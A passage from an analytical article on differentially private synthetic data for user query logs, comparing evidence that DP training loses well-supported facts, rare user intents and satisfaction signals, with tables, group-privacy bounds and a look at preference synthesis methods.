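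The threshold keeps the test of memory from penalising DP for hiding facts that appear in only one record, which is what DP should do. Liu and colleagues argue that a fact in hundreds of independent records is knowledge about a population, which a useful method has to preserve. They give the example of hospital notes that describe the same illness thousands of times. A generator that writes fluent notes but loses the basic facts about the illness has preserved little of value.

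The generator and the learner start from the same public version of Gemma 3, with either 1 billion or 4 billion parameters (1B or 4B), so the learner gets no help from a stronger teacher. The generator trains on roughly 200,000 private articles and writes a synthetic collection. The learner, a fresh copy of the original model, then trains on that collection by a fixed recipe and answers the questions.

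Short factual questions are easy to mark, but they cover only part of what a company might want from its data. Liu and colleagues assume that a model which cannot recall well-supported facts is unlikely to have learned less definite skills from the same text. That seems reasonable for medical or legal knowledge, but less obvious for a skill such as interpreting a vague request, which a model could learn without remembering any names.

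### Very few facts get through

The table gives the results for the 4B model. The privacy unit is one article.

| What the 4B learner trained on | GEMINON, % correct | NEWS, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real articles | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic articles, no DP | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic articles, ε = 100 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
| Synthetic articles, ε = 10 | 2.9 | 19.6 |
| Real articles, direct DP training, ε = 100 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
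| Real articles, direct DP training, ε = 10 | 2.5 | 21.3 |

Synthetic text without DP was nearly as good as the real articles. On GEMINON, adding DP removed more than 97 per cent of the gain at both privacy settings. On the news, about a fifth of the gain remained at ε = 100 and a tenth at ε = 10. Most of the facts were therefore lost even at ε = 100, which provides no meaningful formal guarantee.

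The table above uses the detailed results in the paper's appendix, which agree with the summary of *ContinuousBench* on the website of Lillian Tsai, one of the authors. The main text gives different DP results for the 4B model: 13.7 and 3.86 per cent on GEMINON, and 20.55 and 5.79 per cent on the news. These are almost certainly errors, because each is exactly two or three times a GEMINON result for the 1B model.

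On the same GEMINON text, the 4B generator's MAUVE score fell only from 0.83 without DP to 0.73 at ε = 10, while correct answers fell from 92.5 to 2.9 per cent. Two separate samples of real articles score 0.87 against each other. On NEWS, MAUVE fell from 0.74 to 0.43, so the private text lost much of its resemblance to the real articles as well as most of their facts. The idea that DP keeps the style and loses the knowledge therefore fits GEMINON better than NEWS.

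A generator that imitates its training text better does not necessarily pass on more knowledge. At ε = 100, the 4B generator predicted unseen GEMINON articles better than the 1B generator did. But the 4B learner trained on the 4B generator's text answered only 3.8 per cent of questions correctly, while the 1B learner trained on the 1B generator's text answered 6.9 per cent.

Some of this may be due to tuning. Liu and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.0002 for the 4B generator under DP, and the highest worked best on GEMINON, so a higher one might have worked better. For the 1B generator, they tried rates up to 0.001 and chose 0.0005. Better tuning might help the 4B model, but it is unlikely to close a gap of almost 90 points, because the carefully tuned 1B model also lost nearly everything.

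### Where the facts are lost

A fact can be lost because the generator fails to learn it, or because the generator learns it but leaves it out of the synthetic text used to train the learner. To separate these possibilities, Liu and colleagues trained the learner directly on the real articles with DP-SGD. Direct training should have done far better if the synthetic step were the main problem, but it did slightly better on the news and about equally badly on GEMINON. With the 1B model on GEMINON at ε = 100, it got 2.1 per cent correct, compared with 6.9 per cent for the synthetic route.

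The facts mostly disappear during DP training, so a company that instead trains its assistant directly on the log with DP-SGD will lose them too. *ContinuousBench* is strong evidence against using today's DP training to learn new facts, but it gives little reason to prefer direct DP training to synthetic data.

Private evolution, which uses votes from private records to select among texts that a public model proposes, did even worse. Liu and colleagues used it with the 1B model at ε = 10 to produce 20,000 texts from each collection. After training, the learner got 0.2 per cent of the GEMINON questions right, down from 1.0 per cent. On the news it scored 9.2 per cent, down from 9.6, and its accuracy generally fell as training went on. An instruction-tuned version of the model did no better.

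Over ten rounds of voting, the distance between the GEMINON texts and the real ones fell from 90 to 34 on a standard measure. The synthetic texts described plausible creatures, but with invented names and abilities. One of the synthetic news articles gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Swansea. A larger model would make fewer mistakes about celebrities, but it could not supply the weight of a creature that exists only in the private text.

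Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient clipping may explain why DP training loses facts. Names and numbers are hard for the model to predict, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. The generator would then learn less from the factual parts of the text than from its general style. They report no experiment that isolates the effect of clipping.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. DP-SGD clips the gradient of a whole article and keeps its direction, so the parts that carry style and facts shrink in the same proportion. Clipping can make an unusual article count for less than an ordinary one, but nearly every GEMINON article is full of unfamiliar names. The noise may matter more. Every article pushes the generator towards the common style, while only about 200 push it towards Boreling's classification, so the noise obscures the classification more easily.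 Training with clipping but no noise would help show which explanation is right.

The definition of DP does not require the loss in either case. If a fact appeared in 200 records, its count would be twenty times the standard deviation of the noise in Yu and colleagues' histogram of prompt topics, and that histogram used little of the privacy budget. But someone has to decide what to count, whereas a generator is supposed to find the important patterns by itself.

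### How much support a fact needs

News stories vary in how many articles cover them, so the NEWS results roughly show how much repetition DP training needs. Liu and colleagues report accuracy for all questions above a given support count. Subtracting one group from the next gives separate bands, shown here for the 4B model with synthetic text from the 4B generator.

| Supporting articles | Questions | No training, % | Real articles, % | Synthetic, ε = 100, % | Synthetic, ε = 10, % |
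|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 855 | 4.6 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 200 to 399 | 294 | 13.6 | 58.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| 400 to 599 | 133 | 12.8 | 75.9 | 25.6 | 21.8 |
| 600 to 799 | 79 | 16.5 | 92.4 | 36.7 | 20.3 |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7 | 88.9 | 63.0 | 40.7 |

Below 400 articles, private synthetic text added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues say a gain appears at around 600 articles. These figures show signs of a gain from about 400, but at ε = 10 the improvement is convincing only above 800, a range with just 54 questions. Even there, the learner answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as it did after training on the real articles.

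The bands also make the very low GEMINON scores less surprising. Each fact in its main test appears in about 200 articles, and news stories with 200 to 399 articles gained only one to three points under DP, about the same as GEMINON. The invented facts are also harder to guess. When Liu and colleagues looked at each kind of fact separately at ε = 100, creatures' classifications remained partly learnable, while scores for most other attributes stayed close to zero.

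Two hundred articles are only about one in a thousand of the collection. DP training used batches of roughly 500, so any one GEMINON fact appeared in about every second batch, usually in a single article, and the noise could easily hide it. Larger batches would help, and Yu and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for a set of prompts of similar size. Liu and colleagues already used about five times as much compute for DP training as for ordinary training, but they did not show that the method had reached its limit.

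A large company would also have a much bigger log. The noise in the summed gradient does not grow with the size of the dataset, so how easily a fact is learned should depend, in principle, on the number of records that support it and not on their share of the total. If each batch contained the same fraction of the data, a fact with 800 supporting records should be about as easy to learn from 200 million queries as from 200,000. The larger log would contain far more facts with that much support, but each batch would have to be a thousand times larger, which would take far more compute. *ContinuousBench* comes in three sizes, but the published experiments use only the smallest, so they do not test this.

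For facts that appear in a single GEMINON article, the 4B learner's accuracy was 0.9 per cent before training and 0.8 per cent after training on private synthetic text. Liu and colleagues treat this as a check that DP suppresses what it should. The check is weak because the learner reached only 5.0 per cent when trained on the real articles without privacy. It saw each article fewer than twice on average, which is usually too little to memorise an isolated detail. A model trained in the same way on a company's raw log would also learn very little from something one user mentioned once.

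Liu and colleagues plan to release new text every quarter, since newer models' training data may already include the September 2025 news. In late July 2026, the *ContinuousBench* page on Hugging Face still described only the September articles and showed no results from other groups.

### Shorter and less varied text

DP can also damage the writing itself. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on interviews about how someone had died, Reddit posts about mental health, and book summaries. They then compared text generated at ε = 1 with text generated without DP.

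The private text was much shorter. Synthetic interviews from one model, Bloom, fell from an average of 184 tokens to 31, and those from the larger Qwen-2.5 model fell from 203 to 105. In their abstract, Çano and Habernal say the texts are at least 77 per cent shorter, but this treats a ratio of 1.77 as a fall of 77 per cent. The lengths they report for their three main models imply reductions of 43 to 83 per cent. Yu and colleagues also found that private chatbot prompts tended to be shorter.

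The vocabulary also became more repetitive. In the book summaries, the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43–0.45 to 0.31–0.34. Shorter texts normally repeat fewer word pairs, so the difference in length probably hides some of the decline.

Grammar scores also fell, by 8 to 40 per cent, but they are hard to interpret. The software counts errors per token, and it gave human-written summaries a score of only 0.26 out of 1. That would mean about three errors in every four tokens, so it must be flagging a lot of correct text.

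Çano and Habernal also trained classifiers on the synthetic text, which, as in *ContinuousBench*, kept broad patterns but lost most fine distinctions. Classifiers identifying the cause of death from private interviews were right 84 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 87 or 88 per cent without DP. On the much harder task of sorting books into 227 genres, DP reduced accuracy from between 31 and 40 per cent to about 10 per cent.

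These conditions were severe because an ε of 1 is a strict privacy setting and the models trained on only about 6,000 to 14,000 texts. Noise does the most harm when the dataset is small, so a company with millions of logged queries should get better-written synthetic text.

*Struct-Bench* (2025) tests another weakness, using seven datasets whose records combine ordinary language with a fixed structure. These datasets were also difficult for current DP methods. Query logs have this kind of structure when each entry links a query to a click, a rating or a reply.

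### Sampling requests or learning from them

How much this evidence counts against replacement depends on what the company wants the queries for. Suppose a software update on Monday stops one model of printer from working, and by Wednesday 300 people have asked a chatbot about it. A DP generator trained on the log might write a realistic number of questions about broken printers, in the right tone, without naming the printer model or the update.

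Synthetic text that matches only the log's style may be good enough if the company just needs examples of what people ask, because the assistant gets its facts from the answers, not the prompts. The best evidence for this use is that the chatbot win rates were nearly as high with synthetic prompts as with real ones. Liu and colleagues accept that instruction following can improve when synthetic text captures only the general style of requests and replies. They also think MAUVE may be a better guide for such tasks than for factual questions.

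If the company wants its models to learn about the fault, it needs the missing names. Many important queries are like this, because people ask about new products, outages and events before anyone has written a good page about them. The NEWS results are the closest evidence, and they suggest that a fact with 300 supporting records would probably be lost at ε = 10. Users' questions may be the first sign of the fault, and a company that trains only on synthetic queries would miss that sign, though it may be able to get the fact later, once the manufacturer publishes a notice or a newspaper reports the problem.

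Search falls between these two uses. Carranza and colleagues' generator wrote each query from a public document, so it could copy a new product's name from the document without learning it from the log. It would still have to learn from users that they call the product by a nickname or describe a fault in words the manufacturer never uses. The retrieval experiment did not measure whether the system learned such new names.

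Neither GEMINON nor NEWS contains search queries or chatbot requests, which limits how far their results apply to a user log. Queries often only imply facts that a news article would state outright. But a product name can make up half of a short query, so it may influence the gradient more than a name in a long article would. Researchers could test this directly by planting invented product names in a real log, varying the number of users who support each name, and checking whether the names appear in sensible synthetic queries.

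Yue and colleagues and Yu and colleagues came close to this when they planted secrets to test privacy. The DP generators reproduced none of the secrets, even after a hundred copies. That is the right result if the planted text represents a home address, but a loss if it represents a new product that a hundred customers have asked about, and DP-SGD cannot distinguish the two.

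## Whether rare but valuable requests are lost

Any procedure that hides one person's query will also tend to weaken requests that only a few people make, some of which may be among the most useful in the log. Ponomareva and colleagues describe private synthetic data as keeping the overall trends of its source. A request that forty people make in a log of 180,000 may be worth learning even though it is hardly a trend.

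### Three kinds of rarity

An identifying query comes from one person, who might type their own name next to a diagnosis, or ask about a dispute with a neighbour and give the address. Differential privacy is designed to hide such records, so a synthetic log should omit them.

Dozens of unconnected people can also share a rare request. Suppose forty users ask a chatbot how to take an insulin pump through airport security. The question doesn't identify any of them, and a company would want its assistant to answer it well.

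Other requests are rare in the log but common within a small group of users. People who use screen readers may often ask a chatbot to turn a table into sentences, though few other users do. If the synthetic log leaves out this request, screen reader users get poor answers repeatedly, whereas leaving out the insulin pump question gives forty people one poor answer each.

Whether a request counts as rare depends on how queries are grouped. If forty people each word a question about an insulin pump differently, a program that counts exact wordings finds forty unique queries, while one that groups texts by meaning finds one intent shared by forty people. Even when several people share an intent, a query can identify the person who wrote it if it mentions a small town or an employer.

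### What the guarantee permits

The privacy guarantee becomes weaker for several records taken together. Suppose *k* records in a log *D* share an intent, and remove them one at a time to get *D*₍ₖ₎. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Over *k* removals the factors multiply, which gives the group-privacy bound:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{(k)})\in S]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

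At an ε of 1, DP limits the change in any output's probability to a factor of 2.7 when one record is added or removed, and to a factor of more than 10¹⁷ for forty records. Because no probability can exceed 1, the bound for forty records places no useful limit on the output. A procedure can therefore satisfy DP and still produce queries about insulin pumps whenever forty people have asked about them.

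The same inequality sets a minimum number of people who must express an intent for it to appear reliably in the output. Suppose a company wants an intent to appear 90 per cent of the time when *k* people have expressed it, and 1 per cent of the time when nobody has. Ignoring δ, e^(*k*ε) must be at least 90, so *k* must be at least 4.5 divided by ε. The minimum is five people when ε is 1 and 45 when ε is 0.1.

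For a single intent that the company already has in mind, a noisy count nearly reaches this minimum. The program counts the people who expressed the intent, adds Laplace noise, and reports the intent if the total passes a threshold. At ε = 1, six people are enough to meet both targets. The definition of DP therefore does not require a company to lose an intent that dozens of people share.

Such intents are harder to find without a list. In *Publishing Search Logs*, Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2009) prove a limit for strict DP, in which δ is zero. If a procedure reliably publishes a query that many people typed, it must also have some chance of publishing that query when almost nobody did. The chance is tiny for any one query, but the number of possible queries is enormous. The researchers conclude that, under realistic conditions, a strictly private procedure that is accurate about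 frequent items must be inaccurate about infrequent ones. They therefore turn to weaker versions of DP that allow a small δ.

### Where rare requests disappear

A DP generator has to learn intents from noisy gradients, without a list of them. In the stricter chatbot experiment of Yu and colleagues, the fine-tuning run had a μ of about 0.60 when treated as a single Gaussian release. One prompt could therefore shift the result by at most 0.6 of the noise's standard deviation. Forty prompts that all shift it in the same direction could move it by 24 standard deviations, which would be easy to detect.

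Gradients from real prompts with the same intent align only in part, because much of each gradient reflects spelling, tone and whatever else the person mentioned. If a tenth of each gradient's length points towards the shared intent, the combined shift is 2.4 standard deviations, but if only a hundredth does, the shift is 0.24 and the noise hides it. Clipping reduces the shift further when unusual prompts have longer gradients than ordinary ones. This rough calculation suggests why a model can fail to learn an intent that the privacy guarantee would have allowed it to learn.

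The generator may also learn an intent but never produce it. Nucleus sampling, which Carranza and colleagues used, excludes the less likely words at each step. If "insulin" is always among the excluded words after "can I take my", it will never follow that phrase, however much text the model generates.

A small synthetic collection can miss a rare intent by chance. An intent that appears in 40 of 180,000 prompts has a frequency of one in 4,500. Even if a generator reproduced that frequency perfectly, a collection of 2,000 texts would have a 64 per cent chance of containing no example. A collection of a million texts would contain about 220 examples.

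Developers discard other rare requests before any training begins. Yu and colleagues kept only English prompts. Bao and colleagues did the same, in case their embedding models handled other languages poorly. This step removes every request written in another language, whatever the value of ε. Quality filters can later remove more rare requests, because a strange but genuine request may look like a mistake by the generator.

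### Small clusters in a noisy histogram

Yu and colleagues' resampling step adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every cluster's count, so the noise affects small clusters most. The table shows what happens if the company wants as many synthetic prompts as real ones.

| Real prompts in the cluster | Noise as a share of the count | Chance that no prompts remain | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
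| 180 | 6% | practically none | 180.5 |
| 40 | 25% | 0.003% | 40.5 |
| 20 | 50% | 2.3% | 20.6 |
| 5 | 200% | 31% | 7.3 |
| 0 | – | 50% | 4.2 |

The noise hardly changes a cluster of average size, but it makes small clusters unreliable. A cluster with five prompts disappears in nearly a third of runs. When it survives, it often gets too many prompts, so its average size across all runs is still above five. Setting negative totals to zero also gives a cluster nobody voted for about four prompts on average.

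By this measure, an intent with forty supporters is safe only if it has a cluster to itself. The insulin pump question would more likely share a cluster with other questions about diabetes or air travel. The histogram sets the number of prompts for the whole cluster, and the program then picks at random from the generator's texts in that cluster. If only one in a thousand of those texts mentions a pump, resampling will not correct the shortage.

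The algorithm builds its clusters from synthetic prompts alone, so an intent that the generator never produced has no cluster. If forty people have such an intent, their votes go to the nearest existing cluster. The company may end up with forty extra prompts about hand luggage, for example, and the histogram will not show that a request is missing.

### Publishing only what many people typed

Before language models could write convincing queries, researchers tried to publish parts of the real log. In *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009), Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues summed up their approach as "throw away tail queries". Their program keeps only the first *d* queries from each user. It counts how often each query appears, adds Laplace noise and publishes the query if the noisy count exceeds a threshold *K*. For each published query, it also releases a count with fresh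 noise, along with noisy counts of clicks on the top ten results. The web addresses of those results are already public, since anyone can enter the query and see them.

The privacy unit is everything one user contributed. For a chosen ε and δ, the threshold and the scale of the noise are

$$K=d\left(1-\frac{\ln(2\delta/d)}{\varepsilon}\right),\qquad b=\frac d\varepsilon .$$

The threshold rises with *d* because one user might type the same query *d* times. The thresholds below are for ε = 2.3 in the selection step and δ = 0.00001.

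| Queries kept per user | Threshold | Scale of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.17 |
| 20 | 140 | 8.69 |
| 80 | 608 | 34.74 |

If each user contributes one query, a query needs only about six users to be published, which is close to the minimum from the group-privacy bound, but the count leaves out most of each person's searches. If each user contributes twenty, the program almost always publishes queries that appear more than 170 times and almost never publishes those that appear fewer than 110 times. It would therefore almost never publish the insulin pump question, which forty people each type once.

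Korolova and colleagues tried this on a week of searches from a major search engine in October 2007. They could publish at most about 0.75 per cent of the distinct queries, but these made up between 10 and about 35 per cent of all searches, depending on *d*. When they used the published queries to suggest advertising keywords or to study what people fear, the results closely resembled those from the full log.

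The 0.75 per cent figure overstates the loss of intents, because it counts every wording and misspelling as a separate query. A synthetic log should preserve more intents, since a generator can learn from forty wordings of the same question. Whether it does in practice depends on how much those wordings have in common.

Götz and colleagues studied a threshold method of the same kind and judged its output good enough for deciding which parts of a search index to keep in fast memory and for suggesting alternative wordings for a query. Their theoretical measure of quality counts an infrequent item in the output as an error. That is reasonable for a company publishing its log to strangers, but it leaves out any value in keeping rare queries.

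*ORCAS* (2020), a public collection of 18 million pairs of queries and clicked documents, also includes only queries that many users repeated. According to the dataset's description, its filters are meant to keep out commercially valuable information as well as personal details. The log's owner apparently thought the omitted material had some value, and a company training its own models would have no commercial reason to exclude it.

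### A method that avoids rare texts by design

Bao and colleagues apply a threshold to groups of texts with similar meanings instead of to exact words. Their system, Fre-E2T, converts each text into an embedding, reduces it to twenty numbers and assigns it to a cell in a random grid, so that similar texts usually share a cell. It includes each text with a fixed probability and discards cells with too few included texts. For each remaining cell, it averages the embeddings, adds noise, and uses a separate model, vec2text, to turn the result back into words.

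The threshold is part of an extra protection that they call semantic support protection. They point out that DP does not stop a synthetic text from resembling an unusual person's text, which that person might find disturbing. They call a text infrequent if fewer than *t* texts in the log lie within a distance *r* of it. For every infrequent text *v*, they require

$$\Pr\big[\text{some synthetic text lies within } r^{*}\text{ of } v\big]\le\delta^{*},$$

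where *r*\* is the distance to keep and δ\* is a small chance of failure. In the experiments, *r* is 0.5 and *t* is usually 100. For comparison, the closest match for a text from an unrelated collection is typically about 1.3 to 1.5 away.

Bao and colleagues measured recall, the share of real texts with a synthetic text within 0.75. The table gives their results before any paraphrasing. The "no noise" columns show results without the noise or the random participation, but with the threshold.

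| Collection | Infrequent texts | Recall, all texts, ε = 4 | Recall, all texts, no noise | Recall, frequent texts, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaylorAI, user queries | 66% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Instructions-2M, user and system prompts | 90% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| LMSYS, chatbot prompts | 70% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Yelp reviews | 20% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

In the three collections of queries and instructions, 66 to 90 per cent of the texts count as infrequent. Removing the noise raises recall only a little, so most of the loss must have other causes. For TaylorAI and LMSYS, the main cause is probably the threshold, since recall is high among frequent texts. A second problem for Instructions-2M is that vec2text often fails to turn the averages back into suitable text. At ε = 8, Fre-E2T found 98 per cent of the large clusters in this collection, but recall among frequent texts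 was only 0.34. Paraphrasing the output with GPT-2 raised that recall to 0.74.

Researchers have often tested private synthetic text on reviews, such as Yelp's restaurant reviews. These resemble one another, so a threshold of 100 neighbours excludes few of them. Good results on reviews are therefore weak evidence that rare chatbot requests would be preserved.

The synthetic output is also a very short summary of the log. At ε = 8, the 1.5 million LMSYS prompts produced 424 usable cells, and the 2.3 million texts in Instructions-2M produced 89. Each cell yields one text before paraphrasing. Raising the threshold to 400 neighbours reduced the number of usable LMSYS cells to 59.

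Bao and colleagues explain that low recall over the whole collection is a deliberate result of the privacy protection. Their rule treats an intent with forty supporters the same way as one person's secret. It also counts texts rather than people. The LMSYS conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses, with roughly seven prompts per address, so a hundred similar prompts may come from far fewer than a hundred users.

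The threshold *t* cannot easily be much lower. Bao and colleagues find that, with their participation rates and a δ of one in a million, the method works only when *t* is about 100 or more. This minimum comes from the way Fre-E2T achieves privacy without a trusted company holding the texts. Korolova and colleagues, who assumed such a company, could publish a query with about six supporters when each user contributed one query.

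Private evolution, which uses real texts to choose among a public model's proposals, produced texts close to infrequent real ones more often, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Bao and colleagues count this against the method, but the public model may have written those texts from general knowledge, in which case the resemblance reveals nothing about the log. A company that wants to cover rare intents could see the same result as an advantage.

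### Who bears the loss

The best-known evidence on small groups comes from classifiers rather than synthetic data generators. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) compared image and text classifiers trained with and without DP-SGD. Groups with fewer examples generally lost more accuracy. One model that guessed people's gender from photographs was already less accurate for Black faces, and DP widened the gap. Bagdasaryan et al. attribute the effect to clipping and noise, which do more harm to groups that are small or harder to learn.

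Synthetic data can change the size of a group as well as the quality of its examples. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) trained three kinds of DP generator and measured how large each group was in the output. The gap in size between large and small groups narrowed or widened depending on the generator. In either case, classifiers trained on the data lost more accuracy on the small groups. A company that checks only whether a minority makes up the right share of its synthetic log could therefore miss this loss of accuracy.

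The evidence is less direct for text. Çano and Habernal's private summaries were of little use for sorting books into 227 genres, and an average genre probably had only a few dozen examples. But overall accuracy does not show whether the smallest genres lost the most accuracy.

An average score can easily hide a large loss for a small group of users. If an assistant's success rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent for one user in a hundred, the overall rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points. About eight of Yu and colleagues' 800 test prompts would come from such users, too few to examine separately.

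Small groups also face higher privacy risks because an attacker has fewer people to distinguish between. The people who most need privacy protection may therefore be the ones whose requests a synthetic log represents worst.

### Why a model may need examples it has seen once

Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason why ignoring rare examples can reduce accuracy. He assumes that data falls into many subgroups, which could be intents in a log, and that many of them are very rare. A dataset will then contain exactly one example from many of these subgroups.

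The learner cannot tell whether such an example is a freak that will never recur or comes from a subgroup with a frequency of about 1 in *n*. If there are many subgroups of the second sort, they make up a substantial part of new data, even though each is rare. Feldman shows that a model's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least

$$\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of once-seen subgroups that the model gets wrong}),$$

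where τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that appears once in the data.

For example, suppose a log holds 100,000 requests, with 20,000 intents that appear once and 6,000 that appear twice. The Good–Turing formula, a standard way of estimating the frequency of rare items, puts the combined share of the once-seen intents in future requests at

$$\frac{2\times 6{,}000}{100{,}000}=12\%.$$

This makes τ₁ about six in a million. A model that got all 20,000 intents wrong would fail on about 12 per cent of future requests, even though each intent accounts for very few of them. At a strict ε, DP prevents a model from learning much from any single record, so a large share of these errors would be unavoidable.

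The argument applies best when other examples do not help the model learn the rare one. A classifier may have to see a rare bird to learn its name, but a chatbot can often answer a question that nobody in the log asked, because its public training text covered the subject. Feldman's result is therefore a stronger objection for new product names or a company's own procedures than for requests to write a wedding speech in an unusual style.

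If ε is small, a private method has to suppress intents that appear only once, but the group-privacy bound leaves room to learn an intent that forty users share. If a synthetic log loses both kinds, only the loss of the once-seen intents is necessary to protect individuals, and better methods could reduce the rest.

### Measuring coverage by frequency

A direct test would group a log's requests by intent, divide the intents into ranges by the number of users who expressed them, and count how many in each range appear in the synthetic log. *ContinuousBench* similarly reports accuracy by support count, but it measures factual recall after training on articles.

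Bao and colleagues come close to testing directly whether rare requests are lost. They took the frequent texts in Instructions-2M, grouped them by number of neighbours and measured the distance from each to the nearest synthetic text. Texts with more neighbours had closer matches. They attribute this to the program dividing the noise by the number of texts in a cell, which leaves less noise in cells with more texts. But the comparison excludes texts with fewer than 100 neighbours, which are the main subject of the dispute about rare intents, and two requests with similar embeddings may still have different intents.

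A company testing this would also need two baselines: a generator trained without DP and a public model not trained on the log. It would have to count users instead of records, so that one enthusiast who made forty requests was not counted as forty people.

### Remedies

A public model can supply many rare intents without any privacy loss. If prompted for unusual questions about air travel, it may well write one about insulin pumps. It cannot supply an intent that arose after its training, and its output does not indicate how many customers need a given question answered.

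Adding a private histogram would help with both missing clusters and unknown frequencies. Suppose a public model writes 10,000 candidate intents and each real prompt votes for the nearest one. The program then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count and keeps every candidate whose total is above 30. An intent with forty votes would survive 84 per cent of the time. If all the other candidates had no votes, about 13 or 14 of them would pass by chance. Each prompt changes only one count, so using 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 does not increase the privacy loss. The method would still miss most intents with five votes, and similar candidates might split an intent's forty votes.

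A developer can request more text about a neglected subject by conditioning the generator on topic, as Tan and colleagues did with keywords from Wikipedia. But this adds no training data, so if the generator barely learned the topic, the extra prompts may only reflect what was already in the public model.

A company could instead train a separate generator for each group. If each record belongs to only one group, removing a record affects only one generator, so every generator can use the full ε without the values adding up. The small group's requests would then no longer be outweighed by everyone else's. But a group with 3,000 records is too small for DP fine-tuning to work well. Private evolution would suit it better, if the public model can already write in the group's language and about its concerns.

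Giving rare records more weight is less attractive. If each prompt from a small group counted three times in the histogram, one person could change a count by 3 instead of 1, and the μ for that step would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Members of the group would get better coverage but weaker privacy than other users, unless the company added more noise for everyone.

A larger log contains more examples of existing intents. If the log grows tenfold and people's habits stay the same, forty requests about insulin pumps become four hundred. But a larger log also contains new rare requests. When Korolova and colleagues compared logs covering periods from one day to one year, the proportion of distinct queries they could publish hardly changed. Waiting for more data also doesn't help with requests about recent events, such as an outage that began on Monday.

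Some rare requests are easier to collect with consent. A company could pay fifty people who use screen readers to share their conversations, tell them who would read the text, and train on the text without adding noise. For a known need in a small group, this would work better than a large budget for private generation. But the participants might avoid embarrassing or confidential subjects, and people with a rare condition might be easy to recognise even without their names. The company would have to know whom to ask, and would miss needs it had not noticed.

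## Whether signs of preference and satisfaction survive

A synthetic log that contains only queries omits how users reacted to the system's responses. Researchers have found differentially private ways to learn which answers people prefer. DPPrefSyn, a 2026 system, generates synthetic preference data, and training on that data usually produced a better assistant than direct DP training did. But much of the improvement seems to come from the language model that writes the answers, and the preferences came from annotators rather than product users.

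### What users reveal after the prompt

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot "how do I cancel", gets instructions for cancelling an order, and then types "no, my subscription". The second message shows that the first answer failed and that the user wanted to cancel a subscription, but a synthetic prompt modelled on the first message contains neither piece of information.

Satisfaction signals are useful but hard to interpret. Ratings are the clearest, but many users never leave one. A click can mean that a search result looked promising, but people also tend to click on whatever is at the top. Someone who abandons a session may have given up or found the answer without clicking. Preferences between two responses are rarer in ordinary logs because users normally see only one. Chatbot Arena is an exception, since its visitors choose between two.

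Developers have good reason to want these signals. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) describe how a company could keep improving its assistant with automatically collected feedback, and warn that the model might then repeat one user's instructions to someone else. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) is also about learning from users' reactions.

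A pipeline that synthesises only prompts, such as Yu and colleagues', discards these signs of preference and satisfaction. In search, Carranza and colleagues' generator wrote one query for each document, so the synthetic log did not show which documents users chose most often.

### Asking annotators instead

A company can collect new preferences by showing annotators two answers to each synthetic prompt, but the annotators have to guess what somebody else would have wanted. They may favour a long, careful explanation of a programming error when the person who asked wanted one line to paste. They also follow the company's instructions on what makes a good answer. Their choices can train a good assistant, but they don't show how the people in the log reacted.

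The public reward model that Yu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning was not trained on data from the log's users either. They write that a company should ideally train the reward model privately, using real or synthetic user prompts and people's ratings of the answers, but it would have cost them too much to develop their own.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula from 1952 known as the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response *a* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *a*), and that the chance of someone preferring *a* to *b* depends only on the difference between the scores:

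$$\Pr[a\text{ preferred to }b\mid x]=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. The formula allows for people who sometimes choose the worse answer.

In a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the response's features, *r*(*x*, *a*) = θ · φ(*x*, *a*), where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of their weights. Suppose the features are detail and plain wording, and two groups of people weight them differently.

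| Response | Detail | Plain wording | Score with θ = (1.5, −0.5) | Score with θ = (−0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Someone in the first group prefers A with probability σ(1.1), or 75 per cent, and someone in the second group prefers B with probability σ(0.9), or 71 per cent.

Training estimates the weights θ from people's choices. If a person chose A over B, training moves θ slightly in the direction of A's features minus B's, which is (0.6, −0.4). With a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, one such choice changes the first group's weights from (1.5, −0.5) to about (1.515, −0.51). DP-SGD makes the same kind of update, but with clipping and added noise.

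### How DPPrefSyn works

Fengyu Gao and Jing Yang use this model to turn private comparisons into synthetic ones in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (ICML 2026). Each private record holds a prompt, the response a person preferred and the one they rejected. A public model converts the prompt and each response into an embedding, by default a list of 1,024 numbers. The program subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's to get a rough description of what the person liked better.

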